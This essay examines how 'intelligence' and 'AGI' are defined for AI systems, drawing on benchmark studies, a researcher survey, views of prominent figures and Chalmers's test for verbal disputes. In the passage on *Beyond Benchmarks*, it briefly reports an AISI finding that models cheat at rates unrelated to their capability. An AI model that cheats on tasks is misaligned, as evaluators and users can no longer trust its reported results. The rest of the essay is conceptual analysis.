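Some unevenness remains. Most of the errors on those easy prompts involved reading images. Some cheaper models do fairly well on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but can hardly play the games, and even the best models failed most of the professional tasks in GDPx.

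In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) measured the weakness with images more closely. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can no longer contain one. GPT-5 scored 0.631 out of 1 when working from images, and 0.989 when the researchers added a text description of the same information. The format made no significant difference to the 11 people who took the test. On another test, which asks for the missing piece of a pattern, people found the text version harder than the pictures. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the gap may have changed.

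The same paper also reports a general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks. This is consistent with large gaps between a model's scores on different tests, because correlations don't depend on the average score on each test. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on questions in text, and 20, 30 and 40 on the same questions as images. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly and one factor explains all the variation between models, yet every model scores 50 points lower with images.

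This distinction applies to Melanie Mitchell's claim in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026) that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. Her examples suggest she means that a single model may solve one problem and fail a slight variation of it, which is compatible with a general factor. If the claim were about differences between models, it would contradict the factor studies, which found the opposite.

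Mitchell is right that a person who solves a problem can usually solve a reworded version, and that developers cannot assume the same of a model. But her examples of failure are old. They include the word problem about undersized kiwis, which researchers tried on models from 2024 and earlier, and a 2018 network that took a ruler in a photograph as a sign of skin cancer.

She argues that the unevenness comes from limitations built into language models, which learn by imitating text and have no body, curiosity or goals of their own. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in late 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". But three months after her essay appeared, GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of almost all the ARC-AGI-3 games it played, which require exploration. If these limitations were the whole explanation, better models of the same general kind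 should have kept failing at such tasks. Her explanation may still hold for physical tasks, which those games do not test.

Jaggedness also depends on whose idea of "easy" is used as the standard. People who can draft a contract usually cannot multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads, which would seem a strange gap to anyone who took calculators as the norm.

### Reasoning and efficiency beside correctness

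The factor studies mostly compare one test of performance with another. They can show that a model good at history is usually good at algebra, but not whether it reasons soundly or works efficiently. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) comes closer to comparing facets. It tested seven models on 975 questions from four benchmarks and scored each model on correctness and five other measures. The table shows how those five measures correlated with correctness.

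| Measure | What a high score means | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model gives the same answer on three attempts | 0.93 |
| Efficiency | It reaches correct answers in few tokens | 0.92 |
| Robustness | Its correct answers stay correct when the question is reworded | 0.63 |
| Stability | Its written working is similar on three attempts | 0.57 |
| Local coherence | Neighbouring sentences in its working do not contradict each other | −0.08 |

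Most of the measures rise and fall together, partly because of how Şenol and colleagues defined them. A wrong answer scores zero for efficiency however short it is, and robustness counts only questions the model first answered correctly. The correlation between correctness and efficiency is therefore weak evidence that accurate models give shorter answers.

Local coherence is the measure closest to reasoning, and it had no clear relationship with correctness. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, was the least accurate of the seven and the most coherent. But this kind of coherence is easy to satisfy, since a chain of irrelevant statements would pass and a one-sentence answer automatically gets full marks.

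Şenol and colleagues also combined the six scores using seven sets of weights, for uses such as medical triage and legal work. Six sets gave the same ranking. In the seventh, meant for small devices, efficiency made up half the total, and Gemini 2.5 Flash overtook DeepSeek-V3 by 0.662 to 0.657, while Phi-2 overtook Qwen2.5-1.5B by 0.460 to 0.459. Margins this small could easily be due to chance, and the researchers did not test whether they were.

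An earlier version of the analysis showed many more changes of rank. The scoring program sometimes accepted a wrong answer because it contained the right one, as "25" contains "5", and it treated rewordings of the same answer as inconsistent. Most of the changes disappeared when the researchers fixed these errors. The correlations come from 28 model-benchmark pairs, which are not independent because each model appears four times. With so few data points, the analysis can't rule out a moderate correlation, positive or negative, between coherence and correctness. None of the seven models was among the best available in 2026.

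*Beyond Benchmarks* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 benchmarks, reports a much lower correlation, averaging 0.23, between four groups of benchmarks: general intelligence, professional skill, alignment with human values, and value to society. The figure is hard to interpret because the groups mix what a model can do with how it behaves and what effects it has. But it fits AISI's finding that the rate at which models cheat has no clear relationship with their capability.

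Comparisons between individual systems show more clearly that the facets don't always rise and fall together. GPT-5.6 Luna matched an older model's performance at a tiny fraction of the cost, and GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than most people to learn a game but far more energy and money. No study has yet measured performance, conduct, soundness of reasoning and speed of learning in the same large group of models, so nobody knows how strongly they correlate.

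### Correlation and meaning

Even a perfect correlation would not make two facets the same. The philosopher W. V. Quine observed that "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" might apply to the same animals and still differ in meaning. Similarly, if every model that scored well also reasoned well, a high score would be good evidence of reasoning, but "performance" and "reasoning" would still mean different things.

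Correlations also describe only the systems in the sample. Language models resemble one another because developers build them in similar ways from similar text. A sample that also included many specialised machines, such as pocket calculators and chess programs, would show much weaker correlations. This matters for any definition of intelligence meant to cover all kinds of machines, though not for someone choosing between two current chatbots.

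## Which facets different observers emphasise

Between November 2024 and January 2025, Højer and colleagues asked researchers what they mean when they call a machine intelligent, which benchmark scores cannot show. They recruited through Bluesky, LinkedIn and academic mailing lists and received 303 complete responses. The largest groups of respondents worked on language technology, machine learning and neuroscience. The team, based at the IT University of Copenhagen, warned in its invitation that researchers "often talk past each other" because papers rarely specify what "intelligence" means.

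The team drew up ten criteria, largely from Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions. Respondents marked the criteria relevant to their own use of the word "intelligence", and then those they thought current language models lacked.

| Criterion | Meaning in the survey | Relevant | Lacking in models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Handling new types of data and situations | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | Making sense of new environments or tasks | 83% | 55% |
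| Reasoning | Logical inference | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition | Gaining knowledge and skills | 79% | 44% |
| Problem-solving | Solving specific problems in a familiar area | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | Anticipating events and organising actions | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | Extracting useful information from the environment | 63% | 47% |
| Goal achievement | Accomplishing defined objectives | 55% | 32% |
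| Interaction with an environment | Being embedded in a physical or virtual one | 45% | 43% |
| Embodiment | Being situated in a physical environment | 23% | 53% |

The last column probably understates how much respondents thought was missing. ChatGPT has no body, yet 47% did not mark embodiment as lacking, so an unmarked box does not mean that the respondent thought models had that quality.

Only 29% of respondents agreed that current systems were intelligent, though 40% expected future systems based on similar technology to be. When respondents chose which animals and machines on a list were intelligent, fewer chose chatbots than cats or ants, but more chose chatbots than amoebas. LeCun also ranks cats above chatbots.

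### Similar criteria, different verdicts

Højer and colleagues found no significant differences between fields, occupations or regions in the criteria respondents chose for intelligence. Only two criteria differed by career stage. Postdocs chose embodiment less often, and students chose interaction with an environment less often. The groups differed much more on whether current systems are intelligent. About 14% of computational linguists, 27% of respondents in AI and 45% of cognitive scientists said they were, as did 56% of students but only 23% of senior researchers.

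This finding fits poorly with Nguyen's explanation that people disagree because they have different facets in mind. If that were so, groups with different verdicts should also choose different criteria, but these groups apparently agreed on what intelligence requires and disagreed on whether language models have it. Small sample size alone doesn't explain the result, because the sample was large enough to reveal differences in the verdicts.

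But the survey tested Nguyen's idea only indirectly. Respondents could mark any number of criteria and marked 6.6 on average, so two people could choose the same criteria but disagree about which mattered most. None of the ten criteria concerns efficiency, so respondents who agreed with Krakauer and colleagues could not indicate that. The analysis also compared groups, although two computational linguists may differ as much as a linguist and a neuroscientist. A more direct test would compare the criteria chosen by everyone who called the models intelligent with those chosen by everyone who did not. Højer and colleagues published the responses, so this comparison is still possible.

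People may also use the same word for different things. One respondent might accept any valid written argument as reasoning, while another requires the written steps to have produced the answer. Højer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. A follow-up survey could describe the same case to every respondent, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's odd way of adding 36 and 59, and ask whether it is reasoning. If people who agreed on the facts still gave different answers, they would be using the word differently.

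Respondents' research goals were related to whether they called current systems intelligent, but not to their criteria for intelligence. The 16.2% who wanted to create intelligent technology, about 48 people, were more likely to call current systems intelligent. Those who study how technology and society interact were more likely to disagree strongly. Both associations were modest, at 0.21 and 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the causation could run either way. People who want to build intelligent machines may judge existing ones more generously, but people already impressed by existing machines are also more likely to take up that goal.

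Most respondents were academics in Western countries, and all were volunteers. Another 86 people started the survey but did not finish it, and many of them stopped just before the questions about intelligence. One respondent who finished objected to ranking people by intelligence at all and reported choosing criteria only "under duress".

The verdicts also predate the systems of 2026. The 59% who thought in early 2025 that models lacked reasoning had not seen that year's proofs, and those who missed adaptability had not seen GPT-6 Astra work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Newer surveys mostly cover other matters. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports one from November in which more than half the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and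 Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews surveys on when AGI will arrive, and cautions that the wording of a question can change the answers substantially. It also shows how quickly opinions can go out of date. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI only a 30% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Alpöge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude the following year.

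### What each group wants the word for

Prominent observers seem to differ more in emphasis than the survey respondents did. Their statements show what each wants to use the concept of intelligence for, but these observers are not a representative sample of their professions, because journalists look for people who disagree.

People who run AI companies mostly emphasise performance at paid work. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some models have already reached a kind of AGI, noting that Claude programs about as well as the company's best engineers. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work. Such definitions suit a business because they describe what customers will pay for. Contracts have also depended on them. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes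 an October 2025 agreement that let Microsoft keep special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared AGI, and required an expert panel to verify the declaration. *Pathways to AGI* notes that a company's definition tends to reflect the strengths of its own model.

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it. It also warns against crediting one system with another's results. For example, OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, came from an internal model more capable than Astra.

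Psychologists design intelligence tests to compare people and predict how they will do, so a test question only has to correlate with intelligence in people, as vocabulary size does. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that training a language model breaks this correlation, because the model could score highly just by memorising its training text. Gignac and Szodorai insist on novel goals for much the same reason. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without consulting the research on human tests. Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception, as they include Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the classification of abilities they use.

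Alison Gopnik, who studies how children learn, puts more weight on exploration. She was one of five experts the magazine Undark interviewed in September 2026, and SecurityLab's *А ИИ вообще разумен?* (2026) summarises their answers. Gopnik doubts that any single ability called intelligence exists, because the skills people use can get in each other's way. Trying to reach a goal quickly differs from trying something to see what happens, as a toddler does by dropping things again and again. Her view is compatible with the general factor in human test scores, because two abilities can compete for a child's attention at a given moment even if children who are strong in one tend to be strong in the other.

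Complexity scientists study how systems with many parts organise themselves, so it is natural that Krakauer and colleagues look for economy of ideas. Melanie Mitchell, who wrote that paper with them, instead stressed the ability to cope with the physical and social world in the Undark interviews. ChatGPT might tell someone with a broken dishwasher to press the red button to the left of the door. If there are two red buttons, a person will look at the machine and probably work out which one to press, but Mitchell doubts that a model could apply its own advice in this way. Researchers could test this by giving a current model a live view of the machine. People also use social abilities to solve practical problems, as when someone who can't repair a car finds a good mechanic and explains the fault.

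The philosopher Tim Crane thinks it is a mistake to look for the nature of intelligence. In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with Arnold (2026), he argues that intelligence, like rationality, is an evaluative concept. Whether someone is thinking intelligently depends on the context. To call someone emotionally intelligent is to judge how well they deal with people, and there need not be a hidden mechanism behind that judgement. Crane regards the use of "intelligence" to mean success in IQ tests as a narrow stipulation. He is partly trying to challenge a picture of human beings that he thinks is common in the technology industry.

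Crane also concludes that superintelligence does not exist, because no single scale could rank people, animals and machines. The conclusion doesn't follow. Without a single scale, nobody can say whether a gifted diplomat is more intelligent than a gifted mathematician. But a machine that outdid both of them, and everyone else, at their own work would be ahead on every scale.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks that AGI arrived with the first large language models. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that those models were barely articulate but already general, because predicting text requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Musser notes that language is a distinct faculty in people, since some who lose it through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. A network might still acquire other abilities by learning language.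 Agüera y Arcas's purpose is theoretical, and he discusses his book on what AI can teach us about evolution, computing and minds in *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?* (Crockett, 2025).

Joscha Bach, who championed AGI when the idea was unfashionable, says current systems fall short because they are inefficient. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact and trained on far less text, yet would learn and reason better. Agüera y Arcas does not deny that the models were trained on an enormous amount of text, and Bach could accept that they do many things nobody trained them to do. They disagree mostly about which of these facts matters, so Nguyen's explanation fits their disagreement better than it fits the survey.

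The computer scientist Anima Anandkumar uses a broader standard than either. She told Undark that intelligence is the ability to learn from data and adapt to circumstances, and that current systems already have it. She helped build an AI weather model that runs tens of thousands of times faster than traditional methods, and she sees no reason to judge such systems by their resemblance to people. Her definition suits someone who builds scientific tools, but it also covers spam filters, which few people would call intelligent.

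The linguist Emily Bender, the most sceptical of the five, emphasises meaning. She says that when a chatbot's answer seems to mean something, readers have supplied the meaning from their own knowledge and experience. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and that it began as marketing for the Dartmouth proposal. She wants people to be more critical of claims about AI. In *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?* (2026), Downes finds her explanation of meaning incomplete, because nobody in the interviews says how people attach meaning to words. Without an account of this, it is hard to tell whether a language model could ever do the same.

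### What the public means

Laypeople's idea of intelligence is broader than what most tests measure. In *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (1981), Robert Sternberg and colleagues asked people at a supermarket, a railway station and a college library to list intelligent and unintelligent behaviour. Other laypeople's ratings of the items formed three groups: practical problem-solving, verbal ability and social competence. Social competence included admitting mistakes and accepting others as they are. Experts' ratings produced no separate group for social competence.

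Social skill is easy to overlook in the debate about AI. It has no obvious place among Nguyen's facets, except as performance at tasks that few benchmarks score. Højer and colleagues also left it off their list, but social and emotional traits were prominent among the further criteria that 35 respondents described.

Less is known about what the public means by intelligence in machines. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected the metaphors people use for AI. One participant compared it to a dog that learns rules when its owner tells it what is good and bad, and another to a child with a very good memory. A third chose the golem of Jewish legend, which imitates life but has no intelligence or will of its own. These comparisons suggest an interest in learning and, in the case of the golem, a view that lifelike behaviour is not enough. But a metaphor does not show where someone would draw the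 line between intelligent and unintelligent machines. Højer and colleagues note that even in a large 2025 survey of the American public and experts, Pew did not ask respondents how they defined AI.

If laypeople apply their idea of human intelligence to chatbots, fluent and considerate conversation should impress them a great deal, because it resembles both verbal ability and social competence. They would be judging mainly by behaviour, which Bender warns about. Nobody seems to have tested this by asking the same people to rate both humans and machines on Sternberg's list.

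### Changing the standard or correcting a test

Sceptics are often accused of raising the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. According to Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people dismiss each skill machines master as merely mechanical in order to keep humanity special. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, but this barely made the news. In *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), roboticists at Brown University accept that language models can write the sonnets Turing proposed as a task, but argue that something profound is still missing.

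Dropping a standard is reasonable if it turns out to have measured the wrong thing, as happened with chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. But Deep Blue won by searching enormous numbers of positions, and it could do nothing else. People who had used chess as a test could therefore give it up without changing what they meant by intelligence.

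The meaning of "AGI", by contrast, has changed even though nobody discovered that broad ability was poor evidence of generality. The researchers who first championed AGI wanted machines with broad abilities, unlike chess programs. They expected machines to surpass people eventually, a later stage they called artificial superintelligence. Musser reports that many people now use "AGI" for superhuman ability, or even for consciousness. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) argues that Turing was interested in the intelligence of an average person, who would fail most of the exams developers now use to test their models.

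Standards can also fall. Musser writes that AI companies, which have an interest in reaching AGI, are now trying to erase the boundary between machine and human that researchers used to keep redrawing. If an executive announces AGI without naming a test, nobody can check whether the executive is using a lower standard than the one in the company's own charter.

Some apparent changes in the standard for machine intelligence are just different people applying different standards. Searle and Block rejected the Turing test in the early 1980s, long before any machine passed it, so a critic who repeats their arguments today is not changing the standard. The demand for physical skill is also old. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon be able to read Shakespeare and grease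 a car. The later "coffee test", often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a cup of coffee.

Critics can guard against the charge by committing in advance to what they would accept as evidence. Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and agreed that completing eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus referred to the list in his response to Huang. Even a list like this could measure the wrong thing. But a critic who rejected it after a system had completed eight tasks would have to explain how the system did so without general intelligence, as people could for Deep Blue's win at chess.

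## Whether separate terms would settle the disputes

Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks set a standard for machines without using the word "intelligence". Nguyen proposes keeping the word and adding a label for the facet the speaker means. He does so in a few sentences, so the reader has to fill in most of the argument, which seems to run as follows.

1. Observers who disagree about whether a system is intelligent are applying different criteria.
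2. If they stated their criteria instead of using the word, their verdicts would not contradict one another.
3. The contradiction therefore comes from the word.
4. A separate term for each criterion would remove it.
5. So separate terms would make the debate more precise.

Nguyen promises only greater precision. He expects people who use clear terms to keep disagreeing, but about a definite question, such as whether a model reasons.

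The evidence for step 1 is mixed. Bach and Agüera y Arcas seem to apply different criteria, but the groups of researchers Højer and colleagues surveyed chose similar criteria and still reached different verdicts. Step 2 is easier to check because philosophers have a method for it.

### Taking the word away

In *Pragmatism* (1907), William James described people arguing about whether a man goes round a squirrel. The man walks around a tree while the squirrel moves around the trunk, always facing him and keeping the tree between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to the north of it, then to the east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Once the people arguing see that the phrase has these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

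The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), counts a dispute as verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. He proposes a test:

1. Bar the disputed word.
2. Ask the parties for a sentence without it that they still disagree about. It has to bear on the original dispute, so that agreeing about this sentence would lead them to agree about the first one.
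3. If they find such a sentence, the dispute was at least partly about the world. If they can't, it was probably about the word.

Two people who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer could stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he stabbed the victim. But if they disagree about whether Pluto is a planet, and agree about its size and orbit, they may have nothing left to dispute once they stop using the word "planet".

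Chalmers also describes a shortcut for disputes about what something is. If one person defines intelligence as success at many tasks and another as sound reasoning, the shortcut is to call the first intelligence-1 and the second intelligence-2, and ask whether the two people disagree about either. Nguyen's "intelligence-X" is the same method with names instead of numbers.

The new sentence used in the test may contain another disputed word, in which case the parties have to repeat the procedure. They may also have no other words for stating their disagreement. If "good" were the only moral term in a language, barring it would make moral disagreements impossible to express without resolving any of them. The same sentence can also cause a verbal dispute between two people and a real one between two others, so each of the six pairs of verdicts among the four needs its own test.

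| Parties | Verdicts on "intelligent" | What could still divide them without the word | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues, LeCun | Opposed | Very little about GPT-4 | None |
| Bubeck and colleagues, Krakauer and colleagues | Opposed | Whether wide success or economy of ideas is the better goal | Value |
| Hinton, LeCun | Opposed | Whether language models keep track of what words describe and can plan with it | Fact |
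| Hinton, Krakauer and colleagues | Opposed | Whether accurate prediction leads a network to form compact ideas | Fact |
| Bubeck and colleagues, Hinton | Agreed | Whether the models have experiences | Fact, but very hard to test |
| LeCun, Krakauer and colleagues | Agreed | Whether good planning would be enough if it took enormous resources | Value |

The first dispute, between Bubeck and colleagues and LeCun, comes closest to the one over James's squirrel. The two sides described nearly the same machine and differed over whether to call it the beginnings of general intelligence. Bubeck and colleagues reported that GPT-4 planned poorly, both in arithmetic and in writing, and raised the possibility that further progress would need something beyond next-word prediction. LeCun would have agreed with much of that.

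Step 2 of the argument fails for Hinton and LeCun, because they still contradict each other when neither uses the word "intelligence". Avoiding the word still helps them, though, because no experiment can test whether a model is "really" intelligent, while the question of whether it plans already has some answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme before writing the line that led to it, and the proofs of 2026 required a great deal of planning. Whether models can plan in the physical world is still an open question, as LeCun says.

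Applying the same test to the word "understand" narrows their dispute further. In Hinton's riddle, understanding means keeping track of rooms, their paint and the passage of time. For LeCun, it means predicting what will happen when something moves, falls or breaks. A model could easily do the first and fail at the second, so both men could be right.

Hinton's claim that the models have experiences is harder to treat this way, because hardly any words remain for stating it once "experience", "conscious" and "feel" are barred. This may be one of Chalmers's exceptions, where people still disagree after they have run out of other words for stating the disagreement.

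Separate terms would start some disputes as well as settle others, because a shared word can also hide disagreement. Nguyen does not mention this problem, but Chalmers points out that agreement can be merely verbal too. The last two rows show an example. LeCun and Krakauer and colleagues all deny that language models are intelligent, but a household robot that planned superbly and used an enormous amount of energy to do so would satisfy LeCun, while Krakauer and colleagues would still object to the waste.

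Separate terms would also make it harder for a speaker to change criteria without noticing. In April 2026, Brown University (2026) quoted LeCun on the need for a model that predicts the results of actions, because "you can use that for planning". After Google's developer conference that year, he gave a different reason for denying that language models are intelligent, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026). He said real intelligence shows when someone solves a new problem without training for it. Nguyen assigned him the facet of reasoning, but this criterion is closer to learning efficiency. A machine could plan well in familiar surroundings but learn slowly in new ones, and LeCun's remarks do not settle whether he would call it intelligent.

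### Hassabis and LeCun on "general"

It seemed that better terms might end a public argument LeCun had in December 2025. He had said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist, arguing that people call their own intelligence general although it is highly specialised. He gave chess as one example, saying that people lack the memory to search very far ahead and play badly compared with machines.

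Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder, Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he regards the brain as an approximate Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. In that sense, a brain can learn anything computable. He also found it more impressive that people had invented chess than that they play it imperfectly. LeCun answered that the disagreement was "largely one of vocabulary".

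If neither side can use the word "general", two questions about people remain. The first is whether a person with unlimited time and memory could learn any computable task. Hassabis thinks so. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, call this "far from an obvious fact" but are willing to grant it. The second is whether people as they are can learn more than a tiny share of all possible tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues say they can't, and Hassabis's reply doesn't commit him to disagreeing.

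Arithmetic supports Goldfeder and colleagues here. A grid of 8 by 8 squares, each black or white, can show 2^64 patterns, or about 18 billion billion. If a rule sorts these patterns into two groups with no regularity, the only way to learn it is to memorise each pattern's group. A brain with 100 trillion connections would have to store more than 180,000 answers in each one. Nearly all possible sorting rules are like this, so people can learn almost none of them. But nobody has any use for such rules, and a person who can't learn them may still be general in every way that matters to Hassabis.

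So LeCun was right that the dispute about people is mostly about vocabulary. Several disagreements about machines are not.

One dispute concerns specialisation. Goldfeder and colleagues expect a system built for one job to beat a system with the same resources that has to do many, and they conclude that the same AI should not both predict protein structures and fold laundry. Researchers could test this by comparing a specialist and a generalist given the same amount of computation. But Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a broad system might catch up by developing specialised parts. Both sides could then claim a single product with many specialised parts as a success, unless they had agreed beforehand on what counts as one system.

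Another dispute concerns how to build better machines. Hassabis and LeCun disagree about how much has to change, but they are closer than their exchange suggests. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Hassabis did not expect AGI to come from models built exactly like today's and thought it might take "one or two more breakthroughs". LeCun regards language models as a dead end and wants to start from different training material, including video and other sensor data.

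LeCun's and Hassabis's forecasts are hard to compare. LeCun called people who expected AGI within a year or two delusional. Hassabis put the chance at 50% within the decade and later said that AGI was possible within five years. These statements don't contradict each other. Hassabis has described AGI as a system that can do nearly any *cognitive* task people can do, which would leave out much of the physical skill that LeCun considers essential. Finding out whether they disagree about timing would require asking both about the same list of tasks.

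The disagreement is also about goals. Goldfeder and colleagues expect to be accused of quibbling over semantics, and reply that semantics matter a great deal when a field is choosing its aim. They argue that calling human intelligence general has led people to define AGI as imitation of humans, which they consider far too modest a goal. They list seven definitions of AGI and reject four as inconsistent, mainly for applying "general" to something limited. Dropping the word "general" would answer that objection without changing any research programme. Their deeper worry is that the name leads researchers to build the wrong thing, but their example shows an effect on how people define AGI, which is weaker evidence than an effect on what they build.

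### Arguing over how to use a word

Suppose a park sign reads "No vehicles" and two neighbours dispute whether an electric scooter is a vehicle. They know everything relevant about the scooter, so by Chalmers's test their dispute is verbal. It still matters, because the answer decides whether people may ride electric scooters through the park.

Plunkett and Sundell (2013) argue in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* that such disputes are common. People who mean different things by a word can still genuinely disagree, because disagreement is a conflict between attitudes, which can exist even when the speakers' sentences don't contradict each other. They call one common type "metalinguistic negotiation". In these disputes, the speakers disagree about what a word should mean in the circumstances, but argue about it indirectly, by using the word in competing ways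 (Plunkett, Sterken and Sundell, *Generics and Metalinguistic Negotiation*).

Some of the dispute about AI fits this description. Bender refuses to call chatbots intelligent partly to make people more critical of what companies tell them. When Brockman said "we're there" about AGI, he was also claiming an achievement for OpenAI. Giving each of them a labelled term would satisfy neither, because both care about the unlabelled word and the respect that comes with it.

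Chalmers accepts that words sometimes matter, and his test is still useful in these cases because speakers have to say what they think depends on the word. Someone who says "This isn't real intelligence" might turn out to mean that hospitals should not let a system diagnose patients unsupervised. Error rates are plainly relevant to that claim, though it is unclear whether they are relevant to "real intelligence".

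Agreeing on what the word means would not settle disputes about values either. In *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, Marques argues that negotiating over words is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. She writes about matters such as taste and beauty, but the point also applies to intelligence. Two people could agree to use "intelligent" to mean successful at a wide range of tasks and still disagree about whether anyone should build intelligent machines.

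Calling a dispute verbal can also be a way of dismissing people who have chosen their words carefully. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* observes that philosophers usually have, so anyone who accuses them of arguing merely about words takes on a heavy burden of proof. Krakauer and colleagues are similarly careful. They know that others use "intelligence" for broad capability and think those people are missing something important, so pointing out the difference in usage does not answer their objection.

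They might insist that capability isn't intelligence. Chalmers would reply that if both sides agree about everything a capable system does and how it does it, they disagree only about how to use the word "intelligence". He would ask what people want to use the concept for, rather than what intelligence is, and then look for whatever serves each purpose.

Chalmers suspects that a single property seldom fills every role that people give to a philosophical term, and intelligence looks like a typical case. A hospital choosing a diagnostic system wants to know how it will handle unusual cases, so evidence about learning and consistency is useful. A journal that receives a proof needs to know whether each step follows. Someone worried about misuse has to consider both what a system can do and what it tends to do. A buyer comparing two equally accurate systems will look at the price.

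### One name for two things, two names for one

Psychologists have names for two mistakes people make with labels. The "jingle fallacy", which Edward Thorndike described in 1904, is to assume that two things are the same because they share a name. In 1927 Truman Kelley added the "jangle fallacy", which is to assume that two things differ because they have different names. His example was treating intelligence tests and school achievement tests as measures of different things, when they overlapped heavily.

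The jingle fallacy can easily arise in AI research. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review in which more than half of the benchmarks had either a contested definition of what they measured or no definition at all. For slightly less than half, the developers reported no argument or evidence that the test measured what it was meant to. Two benchmarks of "reasoning" may therefore measure very different things.

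Separate terms protect against this mistake but make the jangle fallacy more likely. Højer and colleagues listed "generalisation" and "adaptability" as different criteria for intelligence, but their descriptions of the two sound very similar, and almost the same share of respondents chose each. Different respondents could have chosen each one, but the published responses would show how many chose one without the other. If very few did, the survey's ten names probably covered only nine criteria.

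A good safeguard is to require, for any two terms, an example that fits one but not the other. Most of Nguyen's facets meet this requirement. A pupil can give the right answer from memory, which is performance without reasoning, and a calculator performs well at arithmetic without learning anything. "Behaviour" is harder to separate from performance, because performance is itself behaviour that someone has scored. Labelling Hinton's view "intelligence-behaviour" would also mislead readers, since his claim is about what happens inside the models.

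People would still need separate terms even if all the facets of intelligence had a single underlying cause. Benchmark scores do rise and fall together to a large extent, and future research might find that one property of a network produces good reasoning, fast learning and wide success. "Intelligence" would be a natural name for that property, but its effects would still need their own names, just as it is useful to distinguish lightning from the shock from a door handle, although both are electrical discharges. The existing statistics give little support to a common cause of all the facets, because they mostly compare one kind of performance with another.

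### Labels that need more labels

"Efficiency" has already split into learning efficiency and resource efficiency, and resource efficiency can mean success per watt, per joule or per dollar. The meaning of "reasoning" is also unsettled, since people may disagree about whether it requires the written steps to have produced the answer.

If every new term has to be divided further, separating terms might seem pointless. Chalmers's answer is to repeat the test until the parties no longer disagree because of a word, so they don't need terms precise enough for every possible argument. Two engineers comparing laptops may have to distinguish watts from joules, but two philosophers discussing whether resource use has anything to do with intelligence probably don't.

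An ambiguous word can be harmless. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) gives the example of "complexity", which in computer science refers to how efficiently an algorithm uses time or memory but means something different in another context. The two meanings are not comparable, yet each has been useful in its own field. Even within computer science the word covers both time and memory, but this causes little trouble because computer scientists say "time complexity" or "space complexity" whenever a reader might be unsure. This practice is a working example of Nguyen's proposal, and it suggests that people could keep using the word "intelligence" if they added a qualifier when it mattered.

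The comparison makes the proposal look a little better than it is, because time and memory are easy to measure and nobody's reputation depends on which one "complexity" means. Nguyen doubts that "intelligence" and "understanding" can work like "mass" and "charge" in physics, since their meanings shift as new machines appear. His separate terms could shift in meaning for the same reason. "Reasoning model" is already the name of a product type, and a customer could understandably assume from the name that the product reasons.

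### Contracts, policy and prestige

In a Monty Python sketch that Chalmers mentions, a customer pays five pounds for an argument and complains that he is getting only contradiction. Whether he has received what he paid for depends entirely on what "argument" means. The meaning of "AGI" mattered in a similar way in the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, where a declaration of AGI would affect Microsoft's access to technology. The companies could not have dismissed the question of what counts as AGI as merely verbal, since their rights depended on it.

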